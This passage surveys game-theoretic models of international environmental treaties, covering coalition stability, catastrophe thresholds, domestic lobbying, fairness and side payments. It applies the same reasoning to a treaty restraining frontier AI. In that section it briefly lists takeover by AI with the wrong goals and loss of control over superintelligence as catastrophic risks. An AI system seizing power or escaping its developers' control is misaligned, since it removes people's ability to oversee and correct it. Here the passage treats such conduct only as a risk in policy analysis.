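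In one of their examples, four states face the same costs but value the good differently. The first prefers a level of 8, two prefer about 8.3 and the fourth prefers about 9.1. Without an agreement, all four contribute 8. A coalition of all four would choose about 8.6. The first state would gain 0.82 by leaving, and the middle two would gain 0.17 each. The fourth would lose 2.54 by leaving, so it can afford to pay the others to stay. The first three cannot form a stable coalition without the fourth. With a weakest-link good, a larger coalition can therefore be easier to hold together than a smaller one.

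The agreement raises the four states' combined welfare by less than half a percent, from 1,024 to about 1,029. Caparrós and Finus find this pattern more generally. Coalitions are easiest to sustain when the reluctant states want only slightly less than the coalition would choose and one keen state wants much more. But if no state wants very little, the outcome without a treaty is already fairly good, so a treaty adds little. Their result therefore weakens the claim that stable coalitions are small more than the claim that they tend to achieve little.

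### A catastrophe with a known threshold

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, added a catastrophe to the standard example. Every state now also loses X if total abatement falls short of a known threshold T. Let s be each state's equal share of the threshold, T/n, measured in units of b/c as before. Barrett considers thresholds that require more abatement than the states would choose together if there were no catastrophe, so s is greater than n. With payoffs in units of b²/c, his two conditions become:

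- avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for the states together if **X ≥ (s − n)²/2**
- no state gains by abandoning its share if **X ≥ (s − 1)²/2**

Under the second condition, a state keeps its share if the catastrophe would cost it more than it would gain by cutting its abatement. If it cuts from s to 1, the level it would choose alone, it saves (s² − 1)/2 in costs and loses s − 1 in ordinary benefits, for a net gain of (s − 1)²/2.

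Barrett's example has 20 states and a threshold of 600, so each state's share is 30.

| Each state's loss from catastrophe (X) | Is it worth avoiding? | The game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | No | Prisoner's dilemma over ordinary abatement |
| 50 to 420.5 | Yes | Prisoner's dilemma over avoiding catastrophe |
| Above 420.5 | Yes | Coordination game |

In the middle range, a treaty in this example cannot prevent the catastrophe, but it can sustain the standard example's coalition of three, which barely reduces the damage. Barrett found that a higher threshold helps very little. With a threshold of 4,000, the middle range of X runs from 16,200 to 19,800.5, and within it a treaty can prevent the catastrophe only when X is between 16,361.5 and 16,371.5.

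Above the middle range, full participation is stable. If X is 500, each of the 20 members gets 150. If one leaves, the other 19 reduce their combined abatement from 570 to about 567, which is just enough for the leaver to prefer closing the gap itself. The leaver must then abate about 32.6 units instead of 30, and its payoff falls to 68. The other 19 get about 154 each, so they gain slightly by carrying out this punishment.

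That argument requires the members to move first, as in Barrett's 1994 model. Barrett justifies this assumption with the legal principle that treaties bind their parties. The assumption also rules out the other equilibrium, in which each state expects the rest to fail and abates only one unit. States that could not communicate or commit might still end up in that equilibrium.

In the model, the threat of catastrophe does not always enable states to coordinate. The middle range exists because abatement also brings ordinary benefits, most of which go to other states. If abatement only prevented the catastrophe, the two conditions would be identical, and states could coordinate whenever prevention was worthwhile. Uncertainty about where the threshold lies also normally brings back the prisoner's dilemma, though uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not change Barrett's result.

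The same environmental problem can therefore produce different games, so classifying an agreement requires knowing the payoffs as well as the subject. DeCanio and Fremstad (2013), in *Game Theory and Climate Diplomacy*, found 25 two-player games that could describe climate negotiations, including the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and coordination games.

### Restraint on AI: one reckless developer or many small risks

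*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) argues that AI's harms cross borders. If restraint on frontier AI reduces such harms, it is a public good, and a state that develops AI without restraint still benefits from the caution of others. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* covers "mutual restraint" in a separate chapter from weakest links, single best efforts and aggregate efforts. But the effects of each state's restraint also combine in some way, and what a treaty has to do depends on how they combine.

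The case for calling AI restraint a weakest-link good rests on the view that a single mistake would be fatal. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. The team argues that one incautious project could cancel out the sacrifices of every state that held back. If the team is right, a state that races endangers itself as much as anyone, and persuading nine out of ten states to stop achieves little.

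The case for a sum is that each racer adds some danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list five catastrophic risks that rest on substantially different assumptions: takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse of AI that obeys its owner, a war to stop a rival's project, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. They argue that racing increases such risks, which could arise at many stages of development. If the danger rises with the number of racers, each state that stops makes the world somewhat safer, even if others continue.

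Suppose ten states can each race for a private gain, and a catastrophe would cause every state the same large loss. The table shows which game they face for different gains from racing, given as a percentage of that loss.

| Risk of catastrophe | Coordination game if the gain is | Prisoner's dilemma if the gain is |
|---|---|---|
| 2% from each racer, independently | 1.7% to 2% | 2% to 18% |
| 50% from each racer, independently | 0.1% to 50% | 50% to 99.9% |
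| 20% in total, however many race | 0% to 20% | Never |

When each racer adds a small independent risk, the total risk is close to the sum of the individual risks. A state that stops racing then reduces the danger by almost the same amount whatever the others do, and the pessimists' reasoning applies. For example, if the gain from racing is 10% of the loss from a catastrophe, the stable coalition has six members. It reduces the risk from 18% to 8%, while the other four states continue to race.

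When each state racing to build frontier AI poses a large risk, the last one to stop reduces the total risk the most. If ten states race and each independently poses a 50% risk, the total risk is 99.9%, and it falls only to 94% when six of them stop. When the last one stops, it falls from 50% to zero. Each state therefore has little reason to stop while many others race, but a strong reason not to be the only one still racing.

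The last row describes a danger with a common cause, where either every developer's methods can control such a system or none can. Ten racers are then no more dangerous than one, so restraint is a pure weakest-link good even if the risk is well below 50%. Knowing whether developers are likely to fail separately or for the same reason would therefore help us choose between the classifications. A common cause is more plausible if they all train AI by similar methods than if each takes different precautions.

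States may also disagree about the risk. A government that thinks its own project is safe would race where a more worried government would not, and the least worried one would set the level of restraint for everyone. The others would need to compensate or pressure it, as in Caparrós and Finus's model. The MIRI team's proposal includes both. Members would get access to computing power for approved uses, and outsiders would be threatened with trade restrictions and even sabotage.

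The team's proposal would also reduce the number of states whose consent matters. Advanced AI chips depend on a few suppliers, notably the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch firm ASML, which makes essential equipment. The team argues that if the United States, China and their close allies controlled these supplies, other countries could hardly build frontier AI. The weakest-link problem would then involve a handful of states instead of nearly 200, although a member with many chips could still do great harm by leaving.

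### A danger line and a shared discovery

AI restraint also resembles a threshold problem if systems become dangerous only beyond a certain level of capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which AI stays safe as long as a developer's most capable system is within the range the developer can handle safely. Safety research extends that range, while other AI research moves capability closer to its limit. Restraint becomes essential when capability is about to exceed that limit.

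In Barrett's threshold model, one state can make up for another's shortfall by abating more, but no state can make up for a rival's dangerous AI system by building a weaker one itself. A limit on capability is therefore closer to a weakest-link problem, although contributions to the danger can still add up. Research findings spread, so many harmless-looking advances, each by a different developer, could together bring a dangerous system within reach.

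If states knew the threshold beyond which AI systems risked catastrophe, a treaty could permit everything below it. States would then give up less by restraining themselves, which would make coordination easier. Without an agreed threshold, each state could believe that its next system was still safe. Tests that reliably showed how close a system was to the threshold would help an agreement more than better estimates of how bad the catastrophe would be.

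Safety research is closer to a best-shot good, since one team's successful method could protect everyone who used it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a joint safety project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion experiment. It would have substantial computing power and access to leading developers' models. A few rich states could fund such a project without waiting for the rest, though each would prefer the others to pay. Rivals also have some common ground here. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names certain verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as areas where cooperation would benefit everyone.

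But a discovery protects the world only if every dangerous developer adopts it, so its use may still be a weakest-link problem. Developers have good reason to adopt a method that is cheap and doesn't weaken their AI, but in a race they have a reason to skip one that makes their systems slower or less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that tests for dangerous abilities are of little use to a developer that cannot stop after failing them. Safety research can therefore make restraint less of a sacrifice, but it cannot always replace it.

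### When the racer gains power over the rest

None of the four technologies accounts for a central fear about AI, which is that a state that develops very powerful AI alone might gain control over the others. A state that free rides on emissions cuts saves money but gains no such control. Advocates of racing expect the state that develops very powerful AI alone to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every rival. If they are right, a state that holds back could lose its independence as well as the benefits of AI.

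The table compares four views of a race between two states. The numbers show only how a state ranks the outcomes, and the scales differ between sources. *AGI* (artificial general intelligence) means AI at least as capable as the best humans in every intellectual field.

| View | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates of racing to AGI | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
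| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, after adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, after doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. Adding the dangers of a race makes the outcome worse, but each state is still better off racing, whatever its rival does. In the third row, a state no longer gains by racing when its rival holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it still never leaves a state worse off in that row, and it leaves the state better off if its rival races. A cautious government would therefore have little reason to hold back without further inducement.

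The last row comes from Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), which argues that racing alone is much worse than mutual restraint. A rival that expected to be dominated might attack before the project was finished. The state might lose control of its own AI. Even if it kept control, the few people who commanded the system could overpower its democratic institutions. They therefore call the situation a *trust dilemma*, in which each state would hold back if confident that the other would too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

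With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the required chance would rise to one in two. Above 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and a state should race however much it trusted its rival. Inspections that let states observe one another's projects could therefore sustain an agreement in the trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma the states would also need a penalty for racing.

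Trust can fail even when both states prefer mutual restraint. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it races.

Whether AI restraint is a coordination problem depends heavily on how large a lead a state would need to dominate its rivals, and whether it could keep that lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being one step ahead would be enough. They expect rivals to catch up by copying or stealing the leader's models, or to hold the leader back by sabotage. If AI began to improve itself rapidly, the lead could grow much faster, but so could the danger of losing control of the AI.

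These two arguments against racing are hard to combine. The dangers Katzke and Futerman describe are greatest if AI advances suddenly and gives its owner overwhelming power, because rivals then have the most reason to attack and control is hardest to maintain. If progress is gradual and no lead is decisive, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think possible, a state that holds back has less to fear, but a state that races alone also risks less. It might gain a richer economy and a somewhat stronger army while adding a little to everyone's danger. AI restraint would therefore most resemble cutting emissions if progress were gradual, and a treaty could then rely least on coordination alone.

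## The view that states do not behave as single rational actors

In the models so far, each state is a single decision-maker that compares payoffs and picks the highest. Real governments depend on legislatures, voters and donors, and they may also care about fairness or keeping their word. Critics of coalition theory argue that it can't predict who joins a treaty without accounting for these influences. Some of their objections change the predicted size of the stable coalition, while others change only the explanation for what states do.

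### Negotiating at two tables

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a *two-level game*, in which a negotiator sits at one table with foreign governments and at another with the people at home who must approve the result. As Köke and Lange (2013) summarise the idea in *Negotiating Environmental Agreements under Ratification Uncertainty*, each country has a *win-set*, the outcomes that those at home prefer to the status quo, and a treaty is possible only if all the participants' win-sets overlap. Adding another country can never widen the overlap, so the two-level game points towards smaller coalitions or weaker treaties.

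The treaty may not have to be much weaker. Suppose that, in the standard example, ten states consider a treaty that requires each to abate q units, and one state's legislature values abatement at only a fraction v of what its negotiator does. The legislature prefers the treaty to no treaty if v is at least (q + 1)/20, so it would accept full cooperation, at ten units each, only if v is at least 0.55. A legislature with a v of 0.4 would accept no more than seven units each, but that treaty would still give the other nine states 45.5 each instead of 50.

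This comparison leaves out free riding. A legislature may prefer full cooperation to no treaty, but still prefer that the other nine states cooperate while its own state stays out. Köke and Lange address this by adding a minimum participation clause, so that a country ratifies only when the treaty would otherwise fail. In their model, negotiators must choose both the commitment and the minimum before they know how each legislature will value abatement.

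If the same surprise affects opinion in every country, negotiators do best by requiring every country to ratify. If opinion shifts separately in each country, requiring unanimity can be too risky. Suppose the legislatures' valuations are spread evenly between 40% and 160% of the negotiators', and the treaty requires ten units. The treaty then has a 26% chance of taking effect if all ten states must ratify, and a 56% chance if eight must. As uncertainty about opinion grows, negotiators first weaken the commitment to win votes, but when opinion becomes very unpredictable, concessions hardly improve the odds and negotiators return to the level they wanted.

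The 2013 draft assumes that every country is already taking part in the negotiations. In the published version, *Negotiating environmental agreements under ratification constraints* (2017), Köke and Lange find reasons to expect more countries to join the negotiations than single-actor models predict, and conclude that ratification can raise the welfare gains from a stable agreement. But joining negotiations does not yet bind a state, so wide participation in them doesn't guarantee a large coalition. The clause is also open to the objection that states can rewrite it after a refusal.

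*Contesting an International Environmental Agreement* (Cole, Lake and Zissimos, 2026) models interest groups fighting over ratification. In the model, more ambitious treaties provoke more resistance at home, and governments offset this by requiring fewer countries to ratify. Free riding occurs within countries as well as between them, because how hard a group lobbies depends on what it expects other countries to do.

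### How a business lobby can enlarge a coalition

Marchiori, Dietz and Tavoni (2017), in *Domestic politics and the formation of international environmental agreements*, found that industries that profit from pollution can lead governments to join treaties. Their model adds two lobbies in each country to the standard example, one for those who gain from emissions and one for those harmed by them. Each government cares about public welfare and the lobbies' contributions. It first decides whether to join, and the lobbies then offer it money to change its emissions.

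A business lobby pays more to a government inside the coalition than to one outside, because the member would otherwise make deep emissions cuts. Suppose the lobby represents half the gains from emissions, the government values a dollar of contributions as much as a dollar of welfare, and there is no environmental lobby. A member of a ten-state coalition would abate ten units without the business lobby and 6.7 with it. The lobby pays the member's government 13.9 units for this reduction in abatement, a hundred times what it would pay a government outside the coalition, so a government can raise money by joining the treaty.

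The table shows the model's results under these assumptions for lobbies of different strengths. Abatement is in units of b/c, the amount a state would abate alone if there were no lobbies.

| Share of the gains from emissions that the lobby represents | Stable coalition, ten states | Total abatement, ten states | Stable coalition, 100 states | Total abatement, 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 16 | 3 | 106 |
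| 0.25 | 4 | 17.6 | 4 | 89.6 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 47.1 | 8 | 111.4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 66.7 | 15 | 206.7 |

Above a share of about 0.62, every state joins, however many there are. But a larger coalition does not always increase total abatement. In the second row, lobbying raises the coalition among 100 states from three members to four, but total abatement falls because the lobby also weakens abatement in the 96 states outside the coalition.

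An environmental lobby usually has the reverse effect on membership. Once its government has joined, the lobby already has much of what it wants, so it will pay less to get more. In the last row, adding an environmental lobby of the same strength reduces the coalition among 100 states from 15 members to 11.

All of this depends on when the lobbies make their offers. If they offer money for the decision to join, a government can no longer use membership to extract payments from industry, and Marchiori and colleagues find that a stronger business lobby shrinks the coalition. With the same weights, a business lobby that represents half the gains prevents any coalition from forming. An environmental lobby that represented everyone harmed by emissions, and had no opponent, would raise the stable size from three to seven. Real lobbies presumably try to influence both decisions, but the model does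 not combine the two. It also assumes that the government captures the whole value of its concessions to the lobbies. If industry kept most of that value, governments would have less reason to join.

### Treaties designed to win elections

In *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, Battaglini and Harstad (2016) try to explain why governments negotiate treaties that they may not carry out, even though negotiating is expensive. Democracies have signed hundreds of environmental agreements, most of which lack effective monitoring or enforcement.

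Their answer is that a treaty can help an incumbent win re-election. Suppose complying would cost a green party 4, the median voter 5 and a brown party 6, because they care about the environment to different degrees. A penalty above 6 would make either party comply, so voters would have no reason to choose between them on this issue. A green incumbent therefore prefers a penalty of 5.9. The brown party would then break the treaty and pay the penalty, but the median voter would rather comply and so favours the green party. A brown incumbent prefers a penalty of 4.1. The green party would still comply, but the median voter would rather pay 4.1 than bear the compliance cost of 5, and so favours the brown party.

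If holding office is valuable enough, both kinds of incumbent sign a treaty whose fate depends on the next election. They may do so even when their countries would be better off without one. They also promise larger cuts than they otherwise would, to make up for the chance that a successor will abandon the cuts.

Battaglini and Harstad point to the Kyoto Protocol. The American delegation aimed to hold emissions at 1990 levels until Vice President Al Gore, who planned to run for president in 2000, took charge and accepted a 7% cut. After George W. Bush won that election, the United States dropped its plans to ratify. In Australia, a conservative government signed the protocol in 1998 but didn't ratify it, and a Labor government ratified it in December 2007. Elections mattered in both countries, but the American case fits the model imperfectly because the Senate had unanimously passed a resolution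 against such a target. Even a Gore victory might not have been enough to bring the treaty into force.

The model has only two countries, or one country facing a group, so it does not predict coalition size. It does offer an alternative to the pessimists' explanation of why some widely signed treaties achieve little. In this model, the signatories may have had a great deal to gain from a stronger treaty.

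### Free riding or conflict at home

In their 2020 article *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that climate politics is mainly a struggle within each country over who gains and who loses from climate policy. On this view, a government fails to act because the losers at home are powerful, not because it hopes to benefit from other countries' efforts. According to BloombergQuint's *All Politics Is Local, Including Climate Politics*, they believe climate diplomats have spent thirty years worrying too much about countries that cheat.

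They based their case on two predictions drawn from free-riding models. If free riding drove climate policy, governments would match one another's policies and would do nothing without a formal agreement to restrain free riders. They found neither pattern in the record. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard models imply neither prediction, so the evidence cannot count against those models.

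The standard example supports this reply. In it, an outsider abates the same amount whatever the others do. If the benefits of abatement diminish, it abates less when they abate more, which is the opposite of matching. A state acting alone still abates, but less than would be best for all states together, so unilateral climate policies are compatible with free riding. Aklin and Mildenberger maintained their position in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). They are right that a theory doesn't gain support merely because a test fails to exclude it, but their original tests could not have shown whether states were free riding.

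The two explanations can also be combined. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* points out that climate action falls heavily on fossil fuel producers, who lobby against it, and treats this as one source of the global collective-action problem. In the models' terms, powerful losers raise a government's cost of restraint. In the standard example, a higher cost reduces abatement but leaves the stable coalition at three, and in Barrett's yes-or-no model it can even enlarge the coalition.

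Domestic conflict would change the predicted size of the coalition only if governments ignored what other states did. The coalition would then include every country where supporters of restraint had won, which could be anywhere from none to all.

### Fairness and reciprocity

Governments might also dislike doing much better or much worse than others. Andreas Lange and Carsten Vogt added this preference to the treaty game in 2003 and found that it can enlarge the stable coalition, even to full participation. Karine Nyborg later considered negotiators who want to reciprocate both kindness and hostility, a preference that can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

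In the standard example, a state that leaves the grand coalition of ten gains 31.5 units of payoff and ends up 40 units ahead of each of the other nine. Guilt would outweigh the gain only if each unit of that advantage bothered the state as much as losing about 0.79 units of its own payoff.

A sense of unfairness can also break up a small coalition. Each member of a coalition of three gets 11.5 and sees each of the seven outsiders get 15.5. The third member is otherwise indifferent between staying and leaving, so even slight resentment would make it leave. Only the grand coalition avoids this problem, because it has no outsiders. Concern for fairness may therefore make large coalitions easier to sustain and small ones harder.

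It is less clear whether governments have such motives than whether people do. Carattini et al. (2017) reviewed evidence on social norms and concluded that some actors may be *conditional cooperators* in global problems, as they are in local ones. Conditional cooperators contribute if they believe others will. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, asked citizens of the United States and 25 other countries about reciprocity between states. They found little support for restraining fossil fuel use only if other countries did the same, and more support for sanctions and public shaming. This result favours issue linkage over reciprocity for its own sake.

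*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, by Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, reports a related pattern from three experiments in ten major emitting countries. A foreign government's pledge raised public support for ambitious policy only if the pledge was unconditional. This makes treaty design harder, because an unconditional pledge may win goodwill abroad but removes the threat to do less if others stay out, and in the standard example that threat holds the coalition together. Laboratory experiments can test fairness more directly, though their subjects are seldom governments.

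### Whether states keep their promises anyway

The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in the 1990s that the emphasis on threats is misplaced. They held that states generally comply with treaties because they accept a norm that agreements should be kept. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, a lack of administrative capacity or the time it takes to change an economy, so their remedy was to clarify obligations and help states meet them. Political scientists call this the *managerial school*.

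George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom answered in 1996 that states comply so well because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. The table shows why this matters in the standard example, where a treaty requires the same abatement from each of ten states. The last column shows what a state gains at first by going back to one unit of abatement while the others comply.

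| Abatement required of each state | Each state gets | Immediate gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 37.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 50 | 40.5 |

Even if every state complied with the first treaty, we could not infer how states would treat the last one. But a weak norm can still be useful. A state whose aversion to breaking a promise was worth only 0.5 units would comply with the second treaty, which achieves about a fifth of the gains from cooperation. The third treaty achieves more than two thirds of those gains, and the temptation to cheat on it is a fifth of what it would be under full cooperation. So Downs, Rocke and Barsoom may be right that a good record of compliance reflects modest treaties, even though such treaties still do some good.

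In *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, Bernauer distinguishes several points at which cooperation can fail. Talks may collapse or produce a treaty too weak to solve the problem. If they produce a strong treaty, states may refuse to join, or may join and not comply. The managerial school's argument mostly concerns non-compliance by states that have joined.

That is the basis of Barrett's reply that participation limits cooperation even if every member complies, as the standard example assumes. The norm of keeping agreements does not oblige a state to join one. A strong norm of compliance might even discourage participation, since a government that expects to keep its word can't sign intending to cheat.

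A state can also escape the norm by lawfully leaving the agreement. Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut its emissions by 6% from 1990 levels, but its emissions rose instead, and in 2011 it invoked the protocol's withdrawal clause. A norm would enlarge the coalition only if it made governments ashamed to stay outside. In the standard example, keeping all ten states in the coalition would require that shame to be equivalent to a loss of 31.5 units for each state, the same size as the linked benefit that would keep them in.

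## Unequal states and payments between them

The other members could also provide the 31.5 units that would keep a tenth state in the grand coalition. Economists call a payment made to win or keep participation, in money or in kind, a *transfer*. In the standard example, though, all ten members are identical, so each needs the same 31.5 units to stay and none is left to pay the others. Transfers can help more when states differ, because some may then lose so much by leaving that they would stay even after paying the rest.

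### Why identical states cannot buy cooperation

A coalition of four already has too little to share. Its members get 14 each, or 56 in total, but each would get 15.5 by leaving, so keeping all four would take 62.

Three members could still gain by paying a fourth to join. The newcomer needs 1.5 to offset its loss from joining. If the three pay 0.5 each, each ends up with 13.5 instead of 11.5. But each of the three now has a new reason to leave, because it would get 15.5 if the other three members stayed together. The payment therefore works only if the three have committed to stay, which is why Carraro and Siniscalco called such an agreement "partially self-enforcing".

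A few committed states can enlarge a coalition considerably by paying others to join. Three committed states could pay for a coalition of up to seven, although at seven the payments would use up their entire gain. Bringing in all ten states takes five committed states, each paying 31.5. These five end up with 18.5 each, slightly more than the 17.5 they would get as a coalition of five, while the five states they pay get 81.5 each.

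Petrakis and Xepapadeas (1993), in *Environmental Consciousness and Moral Hazard in International Agreements to Protect the Environment*, proposed that such a commitment might come from "environmentally conscious" countries, which suffer enough from pollution to be better off under full cooperation even without payments. If these countries commit themselves and their gains are large enough, they can pay all the others to join. But Petrakis and Xepapadeas also found that more environmentally conscious countries are more tempted to defect. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, objected that the success of such schemes follows almost trivially from assuming commitment, and that commitment is incompatible with a self-enforcing agreement.

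The money could instead come from outside the coalition. When four states cooperate, the six outsiders get 21.5 each, compared with 15.5 when only three do. If each outsider gave 1 unit, together they would cover the shortfall of 6, and each would still be 5 units better off than with a coalition of three. Grabisch and colleagues describe a 2019 model by Ansink and others in which a state can be a "supporter" rather than a member or a free rider. The model has equilibria with support under mild conditions. But each of the six would prefer the other five to pay, so there is a free-rider problem among the supporters too.

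### Large and small states without payments

The effect of size alone can be seen by treating the ten identical states of the standard example as blocks of people and dividing them among fewer governments. A government that rules four blocks counts the benefit to all four when it chooses how much to abate, so it abates four times as much per block as a government that rules one.

Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, derived the condition for joining in this case, in order to test whether larger countries price carbon more highly. Let P be a state's size and R the combined size of the other members. Joining has two effects on each of the state's blocks:

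- The state raises its own abatement per block from P to P + R. This is more than suits it alone, and it loses R²/2.
- The other members raise their abatement by P in each of their R blocks, and it gains RP.

The state joins if the gain is at least as large as the loss, which means that

**R ≤ 2P**

A state joins only if the other members' combined size is at most twice its own. If every state has size 1, this gives the familiar limit of three members.

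Suppose there are four states, of sizes 4, 4, 1 and 1. The two large states form a stable pair, because each has a partner of size 4 and would accept partners with a combined size of up to 8. A small state accepts partners with a combined size of at most 2, so it stays out of the large states' coalition, whose combined size is 8. No other coalition is stable. If a large state and a small one formed a pair, the small one would leave. If the two small states formed a pair, a large one would join and the small ones would then leave.

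The stable coalition has only two members, but it achieves 57% of the gains from cooperation, compared with 12% when the same people live in ten equal states. The two large states make up most of the world, and they already abate a lot without an agreement. The number of members can therefore be a misleading way to judge a treaty when states are unequal.

Inequality can also prevent a coalition. When four states have sizes 6, 2, 1 and 1, even the second-largest is too small to join the largest, and all four act alone. Schmidt and colleagues proved that if no two states are exactly the same size, at most two cooperate, and the largest is always one of them. The coalition of three in the standard example depends on its members being exactly equal, and a member even 1% smaller than the other two would leave.

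States can also differ in what they gain from abatement and in what it costs them. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008), in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, examined each difference separately, using two types of country. Glanemann (2012) notes in *Can international environmental cooperation be bought* that they found the same limit in both cases: without payments, at most three countries, all of the same type, cooperate.

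When countries differ both in how much they benefit from their own emissions and in how much they suffer from pollution, a large coalition can survive without payments. Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2012), in *Asymmetries in international environmental agreements*, found that this requires members that benefit greatly from emitting and suffer little from pollution. Such countries cut very little even as members. Pavlova and de Zeeuw concluded that, without payments, a small coalition of countries that matter is always better than a large coalition of these countries.

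Finus and McGinty (2015) disputed this in *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation* with an example of ten states. Two of them receive 84% of the benefits of abatement, and their costs are less than a thousandth of those of the other eight. All ten stay in the coalition without payments, and their total payoff is 51% higher than it would be without an agreement. Each of the eight joins because abatement is so expensive for it that it abates little, while its membership prompts the other two to abate considerably more.

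This is an exception to the claim that large coalitions achieve little, but the other eight members contribute very little. With Finus and McGinty's figures, the two main states carry out 99.7% of the abatement, and a coalition of those two alone would achieve about 92% of the gains. The example is therefore closer to Pavlova and de Zeeuw's view on the value of extra members than it first appears.

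### Paying each member what it could get outside

A coalition is *potentially internally stable* if its members' combined payoff is at least the sum of what each would get if it alone left. Its members can then divide the total so that none of them wants to leave. The coalition of four identical states fails this test because its combined payoff is 56 units and the sum of what each would get by leaving is 62.

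Early studies borrowed sharing rules from cooperative game theory, such as the Shapley value and the rule of Chander and Tulkens, which starts from what each state would get if all cooperation ended. That starting point is wrong if the others would keep cooperating after a state left, because the state would then get far more by leaving. Johan Eyckmans and Michael Finus, Matthew McGinty, and Hans-Peter Weikard independently devised a rule that gives each member what it would get by leaving while the others carry on, plus a share of whatever remains. How the members divide the remainder does not affect which coalitions are stable.

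In the world with states of sizes 4, 4, 1 and 1, this rule lets the large states bring in one of the small ones. The small state needs 24 units to join. Each large state would lose 30 by leaving the enlarged coalition, so each can pay 12 and still prefer to stay. The large states need no prior commitment, unlike the three identical states that paid a fourth. They cannot also bring in the second small state, because the two small states would need 63 between them and the large ones would have only 48 to spare.

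Payments make an even greater difference when the states' sizes are 6, 2, 1 and 1. The largest state would lose 96 units by leaving the grand coalition, and the other three need a total of 95 to stay. It can therefore pay them to stay, with 1 unit to spare, and the coalition includes every state. Without payments, there would be no coalition at all.

| Sizes of the states | Total payoff with no agreement | Stable coalition without payments | Best stable coalition with payments | Total payoff under full cooperation |
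|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of size 1 | 95 | 143 (three states) | 143 (three states) | 500 |
| 4, 4, 1, 1 | 275 | 403 (both large states) | 455 (both large states and one small) | 500 |
| 6, 2, 1, 1 | 307 | None | 500 (all four) | 500 |

Payments don't guarantee the best of these outcomes. With states of sizes 4, 4, 1 and 1, a coalition of one large state and both small ones is also stable but achieves only 47% of the gains, less than the two large states would achieve without payments.

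Barrett had already argued in *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001) that strong inequality lets states buy one another's participation. Fujita replied in *A comment on "International Cooperation for Sale"* (2006) that Barrett's solution requires a condition that usually does not hold. Finus and McGinty's later analysis is more general because it allows any pattern of costs and benefits in the standard type of model.

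They found that inequality in benefits matters most. Suppose ten states have equal costs, but one receives 65% of the benefits of abatement, another 30%, and the other eight share the remaining 5%. In the table, each unit of abatement has the same total benefit as in the standard example.

| State | Payoff under full cooperation, before payments | Payoff if it left |
|---|---|---|
| Main beneficiary | 600 | 226 |
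| Second beneficiary | 250 | 193.5 |
| Each of the other eight | −43.8 | 5.6 |

The eight need about 395 units in total to stay. The two main beneficiaries would lose about 431 between them by leaving, so they can pay the eight that much. The grand coalition is stable, and the gains from cooperation are 426, slightly more than the 405 in the standard example. This contradicts the pessimists' claim, because every state cooperates even though the gains are large.

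The benefits have to be very concentrated for this to work. Finus and McGinty measured concentration by adding up the squares of the states' shares of the benefits, as American regulators do for market shares. With equal costs, ten states can sustain the grand coalition if the result is at least 0.47. It is 0.51 in the example above but only 0.10 if all ten benefit equally. One state would need almost 70% of the benefits to reach the threshold if the others split the rest equally. Finus and McGinty thought conditions were favourable for cooperation on climate change, because a few industrialised countries place a high value on cutting emissions and many developing countries can cut them cheaply. That supports payments from the first group to the second, but it doesn't show that the benefits are concentrated enough for a global coalition. The published version, *The anti-paradox of cooperation*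 (2019), changed the subtitle from "Diversity pays!" to the more cautious "Diversity may pay!"

*Model of an International Environmental Agreement Among Asymmetric Nations* (Singer and Musacchio, 2009) applied McGinty's sharing rule to a less extreme case, an agreement to limit space debris by removing satellites from orbit at the end of their working lives. It modeled twelve space powers whose shares of launches, based on real records, ranged from 0.4% to 34%, and assumed that each would benefit in proportion to its share. Of the 4,096 possible coalitions, 1,280 were stable with payments. The most effective of these combined the three largest powers with the three smallest, and achieved 46% of the removals that full cooperation would.

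By the same equations, the twelve would achieve about 19% with no agreement. Without payments, the size condition would allow only the two largest powers to cooperate, which would give about 30%. Payments help considerably, but the total stays below 50%. The largest power also has to finance the whole coalition, because it is the only one of the six that would stay unpaid.

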